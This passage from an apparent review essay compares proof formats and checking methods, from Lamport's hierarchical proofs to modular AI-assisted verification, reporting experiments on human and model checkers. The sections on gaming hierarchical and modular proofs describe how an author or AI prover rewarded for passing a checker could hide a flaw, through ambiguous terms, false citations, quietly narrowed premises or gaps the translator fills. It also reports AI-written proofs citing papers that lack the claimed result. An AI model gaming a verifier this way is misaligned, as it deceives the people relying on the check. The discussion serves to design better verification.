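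- Level 3. The lemma: if several numbers all leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, so does their product.

Leron's passage between levels, which he calls an "elevator", explains how someone might think of the proof. Lamport's format has no such passage, although he encourages authors to put an informal sketch before the proof of any step. Unlike Lamport, Leron does not require each step to cite the facts it uses.

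Leron finishes one level of a proof before starting the next, so a claim and its proof can be far apart. Lamport puts the proof of each step directly under that step. This separates the main steps, and he admits that it makes printed proofs inconvenient to skim. He prefers to show proofs on a screen, where readers can open and close the proof of each step.

### Lamport's evidence and his critics

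The case for Lamport's format rests mainly on his own experience. In the 1970s, while preparing a class, he took a half-page proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem from John Kelley's *General Topology* and began filling in explanations. (The theorem says that if each of two sets can be paired off with part of the other, the two sets can be paired off with each other.) He had written five pages when he realized that the proof was wrong. About twenty years later, he went back to it for an example of a convincing but incorrect proof. He read it repeatedly and couldn't find the error. When he started rewriting it as a structured proof, he found the error within minutes.

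Lamport also describes rewriting some proofs in structured form with the computer scientist Martín Abadi. The theorems were true, but almost every ordinary proof turned out to contain a serious mistake, even though those proofs had convinced them both. In their next project, they repeatedly sketched a proof of a conjecture on the blackboard, then discovered while trying to write the structured version that the conjecture was false.

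These stories have no comparison group. Someone who distrusts a proof and spends hours rewriting it may find errors in any format, and Lamport first found Kelley's error by expanding the proof in ordinary prose. The added detail may matter more than the numbering, though structure makes the detail easier to bear because a reader can skip it. A structured proof also doesn't always reveal an error. Lamport quotes a mathematician who failed to find Kelley's error with a handwritten structured proof and found it only when he typed the proof up for Lamport to read.

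Lamport often adds that about a third of published mathematics papers contain serious errors, a figure he explains in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022). It comes from 84 reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*. Bergman, unusually, read the papers with care. Lamport judged that 28 of the reviews reported a real error, and that in 11 of these the result itself was wrong. The sample covers one reviewer and one field, and Lamport decided what counted as an error. He calls the data meagre but knows of no other. The figure is a reason to want better checking, but it is not evidence about whether his format provides it.

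Mathematicians have not been enthusiastic about hierarchical proofs. At Lamport's first talk on the subject, several people accused him of taking the fun out of mathematics. After a 2017 talk, The Aperiodical's *Leslie Lamport thinks your proofs are bad* (2017) reported that Michael Atiyah was less sure than Lamport that things were so bad.

Lamport says the objections he has heard are essentially emotional. Some people find structured proofs too complicated. He replies that the proofs are longer because they include details that ordinary proofs omit, and that a rigorous proof needs those details in any format. Others complain that structured proofs don't explain why a theorem is true. He thinks they are confusing a proof with a proof sketch, and points out that an author can add a sketch at any level. Still others feel that a proof should be great literature, and he answers that its beauty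 lies in its logic, not its prose.

One complaint Lamport quotes deserves more weight. A journal referee found his long proofs tedious because they did not distinguish routine manipulations from surprising steps. A reader with limited time needs to know where a proof is most likely to break, and equally detailed steps do not show where. Lamport agreed that the proofs were too long for the journal's readers and that sketches would have helped. The editor later found another referee, who read the proofs from the top level down and thought the hierarchy might be the only way to make such long proofs both detailed and readable.

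### Students reading levelled proofs

Leron wrote that he knew of no way to prove or disprove his claims for his format. About thirty years later, Fuller and colleagues tested some of those claims. They recruited 300 mathematics students from 50 leading American departments and randomly assigned each an ordinary or a levelled version of a proof. About two thirds of the students read a proof, using standard calculus, that x³ + 5x = 3x² + sin x has no non-zero solution. The others read Leron's proof about triadic primes. The students then answered questions without access to the text.

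| Skill tested | Equation, ordinary | Equation, levels | Primes, ordinary | Primes, levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better summary | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Transferring the idea to a new problem | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Identifying how a claim was justified | 85% | 84% | 54% | 40% |
| Applying the proof to a diagram (equation) or an example (primes) | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

Only two differences were statistically significant. Levels helped students choose a summary of the equation proof, but made students worse at applying the primes proof to an example. The evidence for the benefit is weaker. Its p-value was 0.043, and with nine questions on the test, one result that strong could easily occur by chance. Even a real benefit would be unsurprising, because Level 1 is itself a summary.

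The questions about justification matter most for catching flaws, since a checker has to know which facts are supposed to support a claim. Levels did not improve performance on those questions. But every proof in the study was correct and nobody had to look for an error, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about checking.

Interviews with 18 other students suggest why the format did not do better. Fourteen complained that the levelled proofs jumped around. One kept forgetting what an earlier part had claimed and drew arrows from the claims in Level 1 to their proofs in Level 2. Summaries seemed to help mainly when students already knew the method. The students had almost no practice with the format, and some people who heard about the study thought Leron's proof about primes was needlessly complicated. Lamport's layout might cause less jumping because it keeps each sub-proof under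 its claim, but Fuller and colleagues did not test it.

Other attempts to improve proofs by changing their layout have also disappointed. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, review an experiment on "e-Proofs", which add highlighting, arrows and recorded explanations to a proof on a screen. Students who used an e-Proof retained less than students who read the plain text for the same length of time. The original researchers suspected that the ready-made explanations meant students didn't need to think of their own.

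Hodds and colleagues therefore trained readers instead of changing the proof. In their first experiment, 38 students spent about 20 minutes learning to explain each line of a proof in terms of earlier lines or things they already knew. Another 38 read about the history of mathematics. All 76 then studied a proof that there are infinitely many triadic primes, commenting aloud on each line. The trained students gave about twice as many real explanations (11.5 against 5.8 on average) and scored 0.95 standard deviations higher on a comprehension test. In a later experiment, a 15-minute version of the training given in a lecture also improved comprehension, and the benefit remained 20 days later.

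That is a larger gain than any the levelled proofs produced, which suggests that telling readers to ask "why does this follow?" at each line can help more than rearranging the lines. But this test also measured comprehension of a correct proof, and a reader who can explain every line of a correct proof may also be good at inventing explanations for a flawed one.

### Looking for errors on a screen

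Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, did ask people to find errors. They showed 125 university students AI-generated solutions to grade-school word problems in one of four layouts: plain text as the baseline, text shown one step at a time with coloured highlights, lines of pseudocode, or a graph. In the graph, arrows run from each quantity to the results that depend on it, so they show what each step uses, roughly as Lamport's citations do.

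| Layout | Correct verdicts | Wrong step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive layouts beat plain text on verdicts and on locating the error. The differences in time between individual layouts were not significant.

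Each student judged ten solutions, nine with a planted error and one correct. A student who marked every solution "incorrect" would have scored 90% on the verdicts, which is higher than any group's average. A layout could therefore raise the score just by making students more suspicious. The imbalance also left only about 30 judgements of correct solutions per layout, too few to say much about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced test would have been too long.

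The figures for locating the error are better evidence, because guessing "incorrect" does not help anyone find the right step. The gap between the graph and plain text is also bigger there, at 19 percentage points. But it isn't clear that the graph itself caused the improvement. The interactive layouts also kept the problem in view, summarized the key numbers and gave each variable its own colour, and their scores for verdicts did not differ significantly from one another. The reported statistics also contain a mistake, since the paper gives exactly the same overall test result for verdicts, error location and time.

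The tasks were very easy by the standards of proof checking. Each solution had four to seven steps of arithmetic, and the students had all taken mathematics beyond high school. They also had no time limit, whereas the contractors in the prover-verifier experiment got 45 seconds per solution. The planted errors came from a standard list of nine types, such as a wrong operator or a missing step. The layouts did not differ significantly on any single type, but each student saw only one example per type, so the comparisons had little power. A graph of seven steps fits on a screen, but a reader might do no better with a graph of seven hundred steps than with the text.

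A geometry study comes closer to real proofs. *Augmented Proof* (Harriman, Jin and colleagues, 2025) worked with secondary school students and two-column proofs, which list statements on the left and reasons on the right. It tested a version that organized the information around recurring patterns in the diagram. Students who used this version were significantly better at finding and correcting mistakes than students with an ordinary two-column proof. The ordinary version already had a reason beside each statement, so the improvement came from something other than stating reasons. The published abstract gives neither the number of students nor the size of the effect, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

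### Where mathematicians look

None of these experiments involved expert checkers. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students to judge six short proofs while a camera tracked their eyes.

Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes, and all 12 mathematicians rejected all three. The students accepted them about half the time. On the other three proofs, the mathematicians split 7–5, 5–7 and 6–6.

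One of the disputed proofs, five lines long, was meant to show that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too. It went from n × n = 3x straight to "Thus 3 | n", meaning that 3 divides n, which is true but is what the proof was supposed to show. A reader can fill the gap with the standard theorem that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors. Five mathematicians accepted the proof and seven did not. Under Lamport's rules, the author would have to name that theorem. Checkers might still disagree, but their disagreement would be about whether citing the theorem is enough.

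Some of the other disagreements were about style, and some were about how much an author may leave unsaid. Inglis and Alcock could not tell whether some mathematicians had missed problems or held different standards. With a single checker, the verdict on a gap can therefore depend on who is reading.

Mathematicians moved their eyes between lines nearly 50% more often than students did, and almost all the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Students spent a larger share of their time on formulas (55% against 45%). Inglis and Alcock looked more closely at one of the flawed proofs, which adapts the argument for triadic primes to primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. It includes the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1, but the only prime factor of 9 is 3. When reading this proof, mathematicians often looked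 back one line and then forward again, especially where a line needed a reason that the author had not given. Students did this much less often.

This fits the idea that experts spend much of their effort reconstructing missing reasons. When a step lacks a stated reason, the reader has to notice that it needs one, work out what it might be, and judge whether it is good enough. A format that gives the reason leaves the reader only to judge it. Inglis and Alcock suggest that this could help, but warn that readers may pay less attention when they have nothing to work out, and that detail written for beginners can get in an expert's way.

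The data show no sign that mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely, although mathematicians in an earlier study said they do. On average, they had used half their reading time before they first looked at the last line. Lamport recommends reading a structured proof level by level, starting with the main steps, which would be a change of habit for readers like these. But the longest proof in the experiment had nine lines, and people may read a thirty-page paper differently.

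### Gaming a hierarchical proof

Lamport designed his format for authors who want to find their own mistakes. According to Scientific American's *Computer Scientist Tells Mathematicians How To Write Proofs*, he considers this at least as important as the benefit to readers. The method depends on the author's honesty about what is obvious. Lamport says that people who don't care whether their proofs are correct will avoid errors only if they have to write machine-checked proofs. An AI system that is rewarded whenever a checker accepts a proof is in much the same position. In 2022 he expected routine machine-checked proofs to remain impractical in most areas for a couple of decades. AI systems that write Lean proofs have already made that forecast look too pessimistic.

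Someone who wants to keep the flaw in the running example does not have to leave step 2.2 without a reason. A small change of wording is enough:

```
2.2. x and y are opposites.
       Reason: 2.1, since one is positive and the other negative.
2.3. Q.E.D.
       Reason: 2.2 and A2, since S contains no opposite pair.
```

This has the right numbering, both steps have reasons, and every citation refers to a fact the author may use. The flaw is now in the word "opposites", which means "opposite in sign" in step 2.2 and "d and −d" in step 2.3. The extra level makes the proof look more careful but does not improve it. Lamport's advice to write statements in symbols would help here, because step 2.2 would then have to be either y = −x, which is false, or xy < 0, which does not contradict A2.

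A false citation takes even less effort to write. A simple program can check that step 2.1 exists and that step 2.2 is allowed to cite it, but not that 2.1 implies 2.2. False citations of outside theorems are even harder to catch, since the reader must look up each theorem and check its conditions. The AI solutions to First Proof problems that cited papers that don't contain the claimed result would have passed any check that only tested for the presence of a reason.

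Lamport also points out that if every use of an assumption is explicit, a text search shows where the proof uses it. If a theorem is known to fail without some assumption and no step cites that assumption, the checker knows that something is wrong before reading the argument. This works well when the author has forgotten the assumption, but an author trying to pass the check can add the assumption's number to any step.

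The author also chooses which steps to expand, and can write ten careful lines about a routine calculation while giving only a one-line reason for the difficult step. Expanding every step, however, can make the proof too long to check in full. With seven steps at each level, a proof four levels deep has 7⁴ = 2,401 steps at the bottom. At one minute each, a checker would need 40 hours to read them. If only one of these steps is flawed and the checker reads 100 at random, the chance of reading the flawed one is about 4%. An AI system can quickly produce a proof this detailed in which only one line is false.

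Human checkers tend to give up on long proofs. When Lamport and a co-author submitted long proofs that one referee called tedious, none of the first reviewers read them.

Letting the checker decide what to expand can limit both problems. The author submits only the top level, and the checker asks for proofs of the steps that look doubtful. The hierarchy then makes the search much shorter, at least when the checker can show that a step is false. If the assumptions hold and a step is false, either a step beneath it is false or one of the reasons there does not support its conclusion. In the running example, {1, −2} shows that step 2 is false. Taking x = 1 and y = −2 then shows that step 2.1 is harmless and that the proof fails at y = −x. In a proof with four levels of seven steps, such a search examines at most 28 steps instead of 2,401.

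With the reworded version, the same search shows that 1 and −2 are "opposites" in the sense of step 2.2 but that S still contains no opposite pair in the sense of A2, so the error must be in the closing step. The search is less useful when every step is true and only the argument for one of them is bad, as in "Thus 3 | n". The checker then has no counterexample to follow down the hierarchy and has to judge whether the cited facts are enough.

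## Self-contained lemmas with stated premises

A checker reading one step of a hierarchical proof still has to work out which assumptions apply, sometimes by tracing them up through several levels. Dividing the proof into modules removes most of that work. Each module states its own premises, conclusion and argument, so a checker can judge it without reading the rest. Mathematicians already use lemmas for much the same purpose, but an ordinary lemma often relies on notation and assumptions from earlier pages.

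Barkallah and colleagues turned this idea into a format they call pseudo-formalization. Proofs in this format are structured like proofs in a language such as Lean, but every statement and argument is written in ordinary language. Authors can therefore cite a published theorem or use a standard technique even if no formal library contains it.

### The parts of a module

Here is the three-line proof about sets of integers, divided into modules:

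```
Theorem
  Premises:    S is a non-empty finite set of non-zero integers.
               S never contains both d and −d.
  Conclusion:  |sum of S| ≥ |S|.
  Argument:    Lemma 1 supplies the extra premise of Lemma 2.
```

Lemma 1  (inherits the theorem's premises)
  Conclusion:  All elements of S have the same sign.
  Argument:    S never contains both d and −d.

Lemma 2  (inherits the theorem's premises)
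  Extra premise:  All elements of S have the same sign.
  Conclusion:     |sum of S| ≥ |S|.
  Argument:       Numbers of the same sign do not cancel, and
                  each has absolute value at least 1.
```

Two kinds of link connect the modules. A dependency graph records which arguments use which conclusions. In this proof, the theorem uses both lemmas. The graph must not contain a loop, because if two lemmas relied on each other, neither would be proved.

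The other kind of link records which module another inherits its premises from. Both lemmas inherit the theorem's premises, so they don't have to define S again. Each module can have only one parent, because a lemma with two could inherit contradictory premises, such as "n is even" and "n is odd".

The checker decides, one module at a time, whether the argument establishes its conclusion, assuming any lemmas it uses are correct. Lemma 2 passes. The theorem also passes, because Lemma 1 provides exactly what Lemma 2 requires. Lemma 1 fails, because {1, −2} satisfies its premises but not its conclusion.

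A pass is therefore conditional on the lemma's premises, and one failed lemma leaves the theorem unproved. Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) use the same convention for formal proofs in *ProofGap*. They split textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 small formal tasks, each of which takes the earlier conclusions as premises whether or not anyone has proved them. They note that these tasks do not test whether a model can put a whole proof together.

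Barkallah and colleagues also prove a limit on how much text a checker has to read to check one module. Suppose that no module's premises, conclusion or argument is longer than L characters, and that no module has more than D ancestors. An argument of L characters can name at most L other modules, because each name has at least one character. The checker then has to read at most a constant times L(L + D + 1) characters, however many modules the proof contains.

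This matters because language models tend to do worse as their input gets longer, a problem known as context rot. But the theorem only limits how much the checker reads. It does not guarantee that the checker judges a short module correctly, or that anyone can divide a given proof into short modules.

### From an ordinary proof to a verdict

Few authors write in modules, so Barkallah and colleagues have a language model do the rewriting. Their method has four stages:

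1. Translate. The model rewrites the proof as modules, with instructions to keep the original wording where possible and not to repair anything. Further calls to the model compare the rewrite with the original and send back any module that changes the meaning.
2. Check each module alone. The model sees the module, its inherited premises and the statements of any lemmas it uses. It must confirm that the conditions of each lemma hold where the argument applies it.
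3. Weigh the objections. Another call, the calibrator, compares the objections with the original proof. It discards complaints about typos and harmless omissions, along with errors that the rewriting introduced.
4. Repeat. The process runs several times, and the proof fails if any run finds an error.

The three-line example is based on a real error in a solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution proved the fact about d and −d in an early lemma, then used it in a later lemma as if it were the stronger claim about signs. The rewritten proof included the exact statement of the early result alongside the argument that used it, and the checker rejected the later lemma. Someone reading the original from start to finish would have had to remember the exact wording of the early result or turn back to it.

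### Three tests against ordinary reading

In each test, Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with the same model reading the whole proof and listing its errors.

Hard2Verify contains 200 AI-written proofs for 80 olympiad-level and undergraduate competition problems, with a label for each of the 1,860 steps. With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the module method raised 28% fewer false flags per proof, so its advantage at the step level was mostly in precision. For verdicts on whole proofs, the module method had much higher recall but was not consistently more precise.

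The second test used the 100 papers from arXiv, an online repository, with errors that their authors later corrected. These papers contain 109 known errors. In one case, the author's note explained that the proof of a lemma had overlooked one of two defining equations, leaving it unclear whether the paper's main result was true. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several errors per paper that matched none of the known ones. The module method missed fewer known errors and reported fewer unmatched ones.

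The scoring for these papers was generous. An objection counted as correct if it fell anywhere in the flawed result or its proof, so a mistaken complaint about a sound step could earn credit. On a subset of 35 papers, the module method's advantage grew when objections had to name the flawed result itself. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for the collection, with 35 papers in one appendix but 100 in the main text and the cost accounts.

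The third test used the 16 refereed proofs from First Proof. To select them, Barkallah and colleagues started with 39 AI-written solutions, dropped one AI system whose proofs contained many errors, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. This left 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones, with 24 errors in total. An objection had to identify the same defect as the referees, not just the same place. With GPT-5.5 and web search, the results of a single run were:

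| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole proof | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Checking modules | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Further runs raised the recall of the module method to 0.71 and barely changed that of ordinary reading.

This is the most demanding of the three tests, but it is small. The difference in recall is about three errors out of 24. An AI judge decided which objections matched the referees', and when Barkallah and colleagues checked eight matches credited to their own method, they disagreed with two. They report no similar check for ordinary reading, so it is hard to tell how much these mistakes affect the comparison. The test also included only three correct proofs, which is very little evidence of how often the method would reject a sound one.

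The method costs nine to ten times as much per run as ordinary reading. Checking a proof once cost about 17 cents on Hard2Verify, compared with 2 cents for ordinary reading. For the arXiv papers, a run cost about 97 cents, compared with 9 cents. Spending the same money on additional ordinary readings would not have matched the method's performance, since extra runs raise recall but also add false alarms.

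### Which part of the method helps

To find out where the improvement came from, Barkallah and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time and repeated the Hard2Verify test.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No check that the rewrite is faithful | Slightly worse than the full method, and about a quarter cheaper |
| One call reads all the modules together | Worse than the full method, but better than ordinary reading at every setting |
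| No weighing of objections | Worse than ordinary reading |
| No rewrite; one call per original step, with the whole solution in view | Higher precision, but much lower recall |
| No rewrite; one call per original step, with only the problem in view | Worse on both measures than with the whole solution in view |

Translation helped even when nobody checked the modules separately. This is probably because the rewrite has to state what each lemma claims and assumes, which makes a mismatch between what an author proved and what the author used easier to see, even for a checker who reads everything at once. But the model in this version also received the original solution, so it received the argument twice. Barkallah and colleagues did not test an ordinary paraphrase, which might have produced some of the same improvement.

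Splitting the work into small calls does not explain the improvement. Solutions averaged 9.3 original steps and 9.9 modules, so checking step by step took almost as many calls as checking module by module. Yet step-by-step checking with the whole solution in view took about 56 calls per solution to match the recall of a single ordinary reading. Without the surrounding solution, the model had no information about which premises a step could use. Isolating part of a proof seems useful only if someone first writes down its premises.

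The calibrator's importance also complicates the case for isolation. On Hard2Verify, it weighed objections, but it also regraded every original step and could add errors that the module checks had missed. The final verdict therefore came from a review of the whole proof, informed by a list of suspected errors.

A checker can also focus on one part of a proof while seeing the rest. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives a model the entire solution and asks it to look for errors in one passage at a time. Another call then decides whether each proposed error is real and serious. On research-level problems, when rejections of valid solutions were limited to 5%, the method rejected 58% of invalid solutions, compared with 36% for repeated votes on the whole solution. This suggests that focusing on a passage may matter more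 than isolating it, but the method was not compared with checking isolated modules, and both stages contributed to the result.

### Naming the source of every fact

Yifeng Sun takes a stricter approach to premises in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*. The checker does not begin by looking for errors. It tries to write out each step in more detail, and treats failure to do so as a sign of trouble. For each step, it sorts the facts it needs into three groups:

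- Local premises come from the proof itself and must still be in force at that step.
- Outside results come from the literature. Each needs an exact statement, a proof or precise source, and a reason why it applies.
- Background rules cover routine algebra and logic.

One step in the familiar proof that √2 is irrational is that a is even because a² is even. The local premises are that a is an integer and that a² is even. The outside result is that any integer with an even square is even. It then follows by basic logic that a is even.

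Every step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" when the detailed version is complete and every outside result has support. It becomes "flawed" only if the checker can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it can be reopened after a second look if the complaint was about wording or convention. The proof passes only when every step is verified. If there is no progress for five rounds in a row, the checker rejects the proof even though it has found no error.

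Sun tested this method on 21 research proofs, 11 valid and 10 flawed, with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model. The figures are averages over three trials.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Whole proof, with instructions to be strict | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Sentence by sentence, without sorting facts | 9 | 9 | 18 |
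| Full method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The full method accepted no flawed proofs but failed to verify three valid ones. Compared with reading sentence by sentence, it caught one more flawed proof and failed to verify one more valid one. The sample is too small to show that naming the source of each fact helps, but the trade is reasonable for someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting flawed proofs.

A simpler method may have done even better. Sun asked another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find any flaws or non-trivial gaps, and it correctly judged all 21 proofs. But the proofs came from the public First Proof problems, and Sun suspects that Gemini's training had included discussions of them. For the other methods, Sun discarded any run whose logs showed that the model had come across First Proof material.

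### A false rule in a tidy proof

Ordinary whole-proof reading caught most of the flawed proofs in this test, but it consistently missed the flaw in a proof by Aletheia, an AI research agent. That proof used a false general rule in an otherwise orderly argument. It calculated the same number in two ways. One calculation correctly gave 1 or −1 and the other gave 0. Aletheia concluded from this contradiction that the object in question could not exist.

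The second calculation used the Euler characteristic, a whole number that describes the shape of a space. Aletheia's proof used the rule that if one space covers another k times, its Euler characteristic is k times as large. This is true for finite spaces, but the proof needed a version for infinite ones, where the rule can fail. The proof listed technical conditions for the rule, as a real theorem would, and confirmed that they held, so a checker who only verified that the rule applied would have missed the error.

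Sun's method requires a proof or source for the rule itself, and none exists. In the main trials, the checker rejected the proof every time. Sun then ran the checker ten more times on a shortened version containing only the faulty argument, and it accepted the false rule once. In some of the rejections, the checker objected that the rule contradicted facts established earlier, which is a poor reason because an argument by contradiction is supposed to end in a contradiction.

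The three valid proofs failed because of conventions that specialists leave unstated. One proof was about groups that researchers in the area assume are linear, meaning matrices can represent them. The general definition does not require this, so the checker did not add the assumption. It verified the proof once Sun supplied the assumption and a sketch of the reference solution.

The other two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem described only as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, although the entries are normally positive in the intended application.

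An author could have prevented all three objections by adding a short premise, such as "all diagonal entries are positive". The omission is easy to fix if the author is available to reply. It is a bigger problem when an automatic filter discards rejected proofs, because the filter might discard a sound argument for omitting an assumption that every specialist would grant.

*Visored* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to enforce such conditions. An author writes in fixed sentence patterns that begin with words such as "Let", "Assume" and "Then". The program rejects an expression like 1/x unless it can derive that x is not zero. So far, the prototype handles only fairly elementary algebra, inequalities and set theory.

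### When the translation changes the proof

A checker who reads a translation of a proof may find errors that are not in the original, or miss errors that are. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check proofs written in ordinary language. Experts reviewed its output on 137 proofs, 56 of which were fully correct. The system reported errors in 11 of those 56 and marked another 4 as incomplete.

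Changes that make a proof look better are harder to notice than changes that make it look worse. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways a successful Lean proof can hide a flaw. The author may argue from a to b and then from b to c, while the Lean proof goes directly from a to c and never tests the author's faulty steps. Or the Lean version may add an assumption, reverse an implication or weaken the conclusion.

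They therefore give each translated statement a faithfulness score

√(P × C) × H,

where P measures how well the premises survive translation, C does the same for the conclusion, and H rates the overall match, including the direction of any implication. All three lie between 0 and 1. Because the score multiplies them, a perfectly preserved conclusion cannot make up for lost premises. Lean's result counts as strong evidence only if the score is high enough.

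Wang and colleagues tested the method on 350 AI-written proofs of olympiad-style problems. The task was to find the first wrong step or recognize that the proof was correct.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Full method | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Full method with a looser faithfulness requirement | 70.9% | 70.9% |

Loosening the requirement eliminated the benefit of using Lean for the stronger model. The smaller model lost only about three points, probably because its own reading was much less reliable.

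In Barkallah and colleagues' test, removing the faithfulness check did much less harm. Their translations stay in ordinary language, which leaves fewer opportunities to change the meaning, and their calibrator still had access to the original. But the provers in this test had not learned to exploit the translator, so the result may not hold for provers that have.

### Keeping the flaw in a modular proof

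No experiment has yet trained an author against a checker of modules. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write in the format directly, which would let the author choose where the modules begin and end.

The crudest trick is to put the entire proof into one module, which satisfies the basic definition but leaves the checker reading the whole proof. A length limit prevents this, but an author could respond with many small modules about routine facts and one lemma that restates the theorem. *LEAP* (2026) reports an accidental version of this problem in an AI system that writes Lean proofs. The system expanded the definitions in a goal, folded them back, and proposed the original goal as a new lemma. Lean accepted the decomposition even though it made no progress. Barkallah and colleagues tell their translator not to produce such trivial decompositions.

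This format should make it difficult to prove a weak lemma and then use it as a strong one, since the checker sees exactly what the lemma says. That is how the method caught the olympiad error. But the ambiguous word "opposites", which hid the flaw in the hierarchical version, can still hide it here. Suppose Lemma 1 concludes that "S contains no opposites", and Lemma 2 takes the same sentence as its premise. Each lemma is valid under a different meaning of the word, and the two sentences match word for word in the theorem, so all three modules pass despite the flaw.

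Barkallah and colleagues' method requires precise definitions and instructs the checker to reject a term used in two senses. But someone who sees one module at a time may encounter only one of the senses. In the First Proof test, the instructions also told the checker to accept a term if some coherent reading made every use of it correct. The calibrator could not raise new objections. A separate pass that compares the meaning of each important term across all the modules would make a change of meaning harder to hide.

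The translator may also fill gaps that the author left in a proof. For example, Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians disagreed about a proof that goes straight from n × n = 3x to "Thus 3 | n". A model rewriting that step might add "because 3 is prime", and the module would then pass although the author never gave the reason. Barkallah and colleagues forbid such additions and, in the First Proof test, tell the translator to write "None" where the original gives no argument. Their faithfulness check can trigger a new translation, but only a limited number of times. On Hard2Verify, the process went ahead after the third attempt even if the check still found discrepancies.

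The calibrator can still find a gap that the translator has repaired if it reads the original afresh, as it did on Hard2Verify, but not if it only reviews existing objections, as in the First Proof test, because the repair prevents the objection from being raised. An author rewarded for passing could learn to leave the kinds of gap that the translator tends to fill.

A false premise is harder to hide for long. Lemma 2 can assume that all elements of S have the same sign because any module that uses the lemma must first establish this. A dishonest author could add "throughout, all elements of S have the same sign" to the theorem's premises, and every lemma would inherit it. Each module would then be valid, but the theorem would cover fewer sets than the original claim, excluding {1, −2}, for example.

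Someone therefore has to compare the final theorem with the one the author was supposed to prove. In the First Proof test, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check for extra assumptions, weaker conclusions and missing cases. Such comparisons can still miss errors. In *M2F* (2026), several leading AI models compared the meanings and noticed nothing wrong with the statement of a benchmark problem, but attempts at formal proof then helped experts find an error in it. A human reader can at least make this comparison without checking the proof, since it involves only two statements and the definitions they use.

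## Case lists and checklists

When a proof omits a case, every line in it may still be true, and the only sign of the flaw is the missing argument. A checker can catch a narrowed theorem more directly, by comparing two statements that are both on the page.

Authors can guard against missing cases by listing their cases and proving that the list is complete. Checkers can use a checklist, a fixed set of things to look for in any proof, including missing cases.

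### Why omissions are hard to see

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by asking language models to remove wrong words from lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions and add missing ones. Some lists were complete, some had two extra wrong words, and some lacked two right ones. A model with 14 billion parameters caught 86% of the wrong words but restored only 15% of the missing ones. A model about five times larger restored 38%, but it also added an average of more than five unsupported words to each list that was already complete.

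Synonyms are a matter of judgement, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with exact rules, such as "contains a double letter", applied to 15 words that the model could see. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrong entries and 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct lists and additions to 54% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, its detection rate was 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, and the latter was not distinguishable from zero.

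A reviewer can test a wrong entry by looking at it, but has to think of a missing entry before testing it. Chen and colleagues show that this limits even a reviewer who judges every candidate perfectly. To establish that nothing is missing, the reviewer must either try every candidate or have a separate guarantee of coverage.

Models are much better at noticing that something is missing when its place is marked. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a poem and a copy with some lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. Three models that scored about 99.5% at finding inserted lines scored between 30% and 74% at finding deleted ones. Across poems, number sequences and code, putting a placeholder at each deletion raised scores by 35.7% on average. These models are now old, but the result supports formats that give every case a visible slot.

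For proofs, the evidence is less clear. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 97 wrong proofs by type of error. Before special training, its smallest checker rejected 43% of the proofs with incomplete logic, 53% of those with unjustified assumptions and 41% of those with invented results. Incomplete proofs were therefore hard to catch, but no harder than proofs with invented results. Missing cases are only part of the "incomplete logic" category. *ComBench* (2026), which tested AI systems on olympiad combinatorics, found that incomplete case analysis, false lemmas, faulty induction and unjustified leaps together accounted for 25.5% of failed proofs.

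### Turning an omission into a claim

Suppose an author wants to prove a result R from assumptions A by splitting the problem into cases C₁, …, Cₙ. The proof needs two things:

- For each case Cᵢ, an argument that A and Cᵢ together imply R.
- An argument that A implies C₁ or C₂ or … or Cₙ.

The second item is the coverage claim, which states that the cases include every possibility. Lamport's format requires it in the closing step of a proof by cases, but ordinary proofs often leave it unstated. The cases may overlap unless the proof is counting something, because it would then count the overlap twice.

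Here is the running example about sets of non-zero integers with no opposite pair, rewritten with an explicit case list:

```
Case 1.    All elements of S are positive.
           Each is at least 1, so their sum is at least |S|.
Case 2.    All elements of S are negative.
           Apply Case 1 to the set of their negatives.
Coverage.  S has no opposite pair, so Case 1 or Case 2 holds.
```

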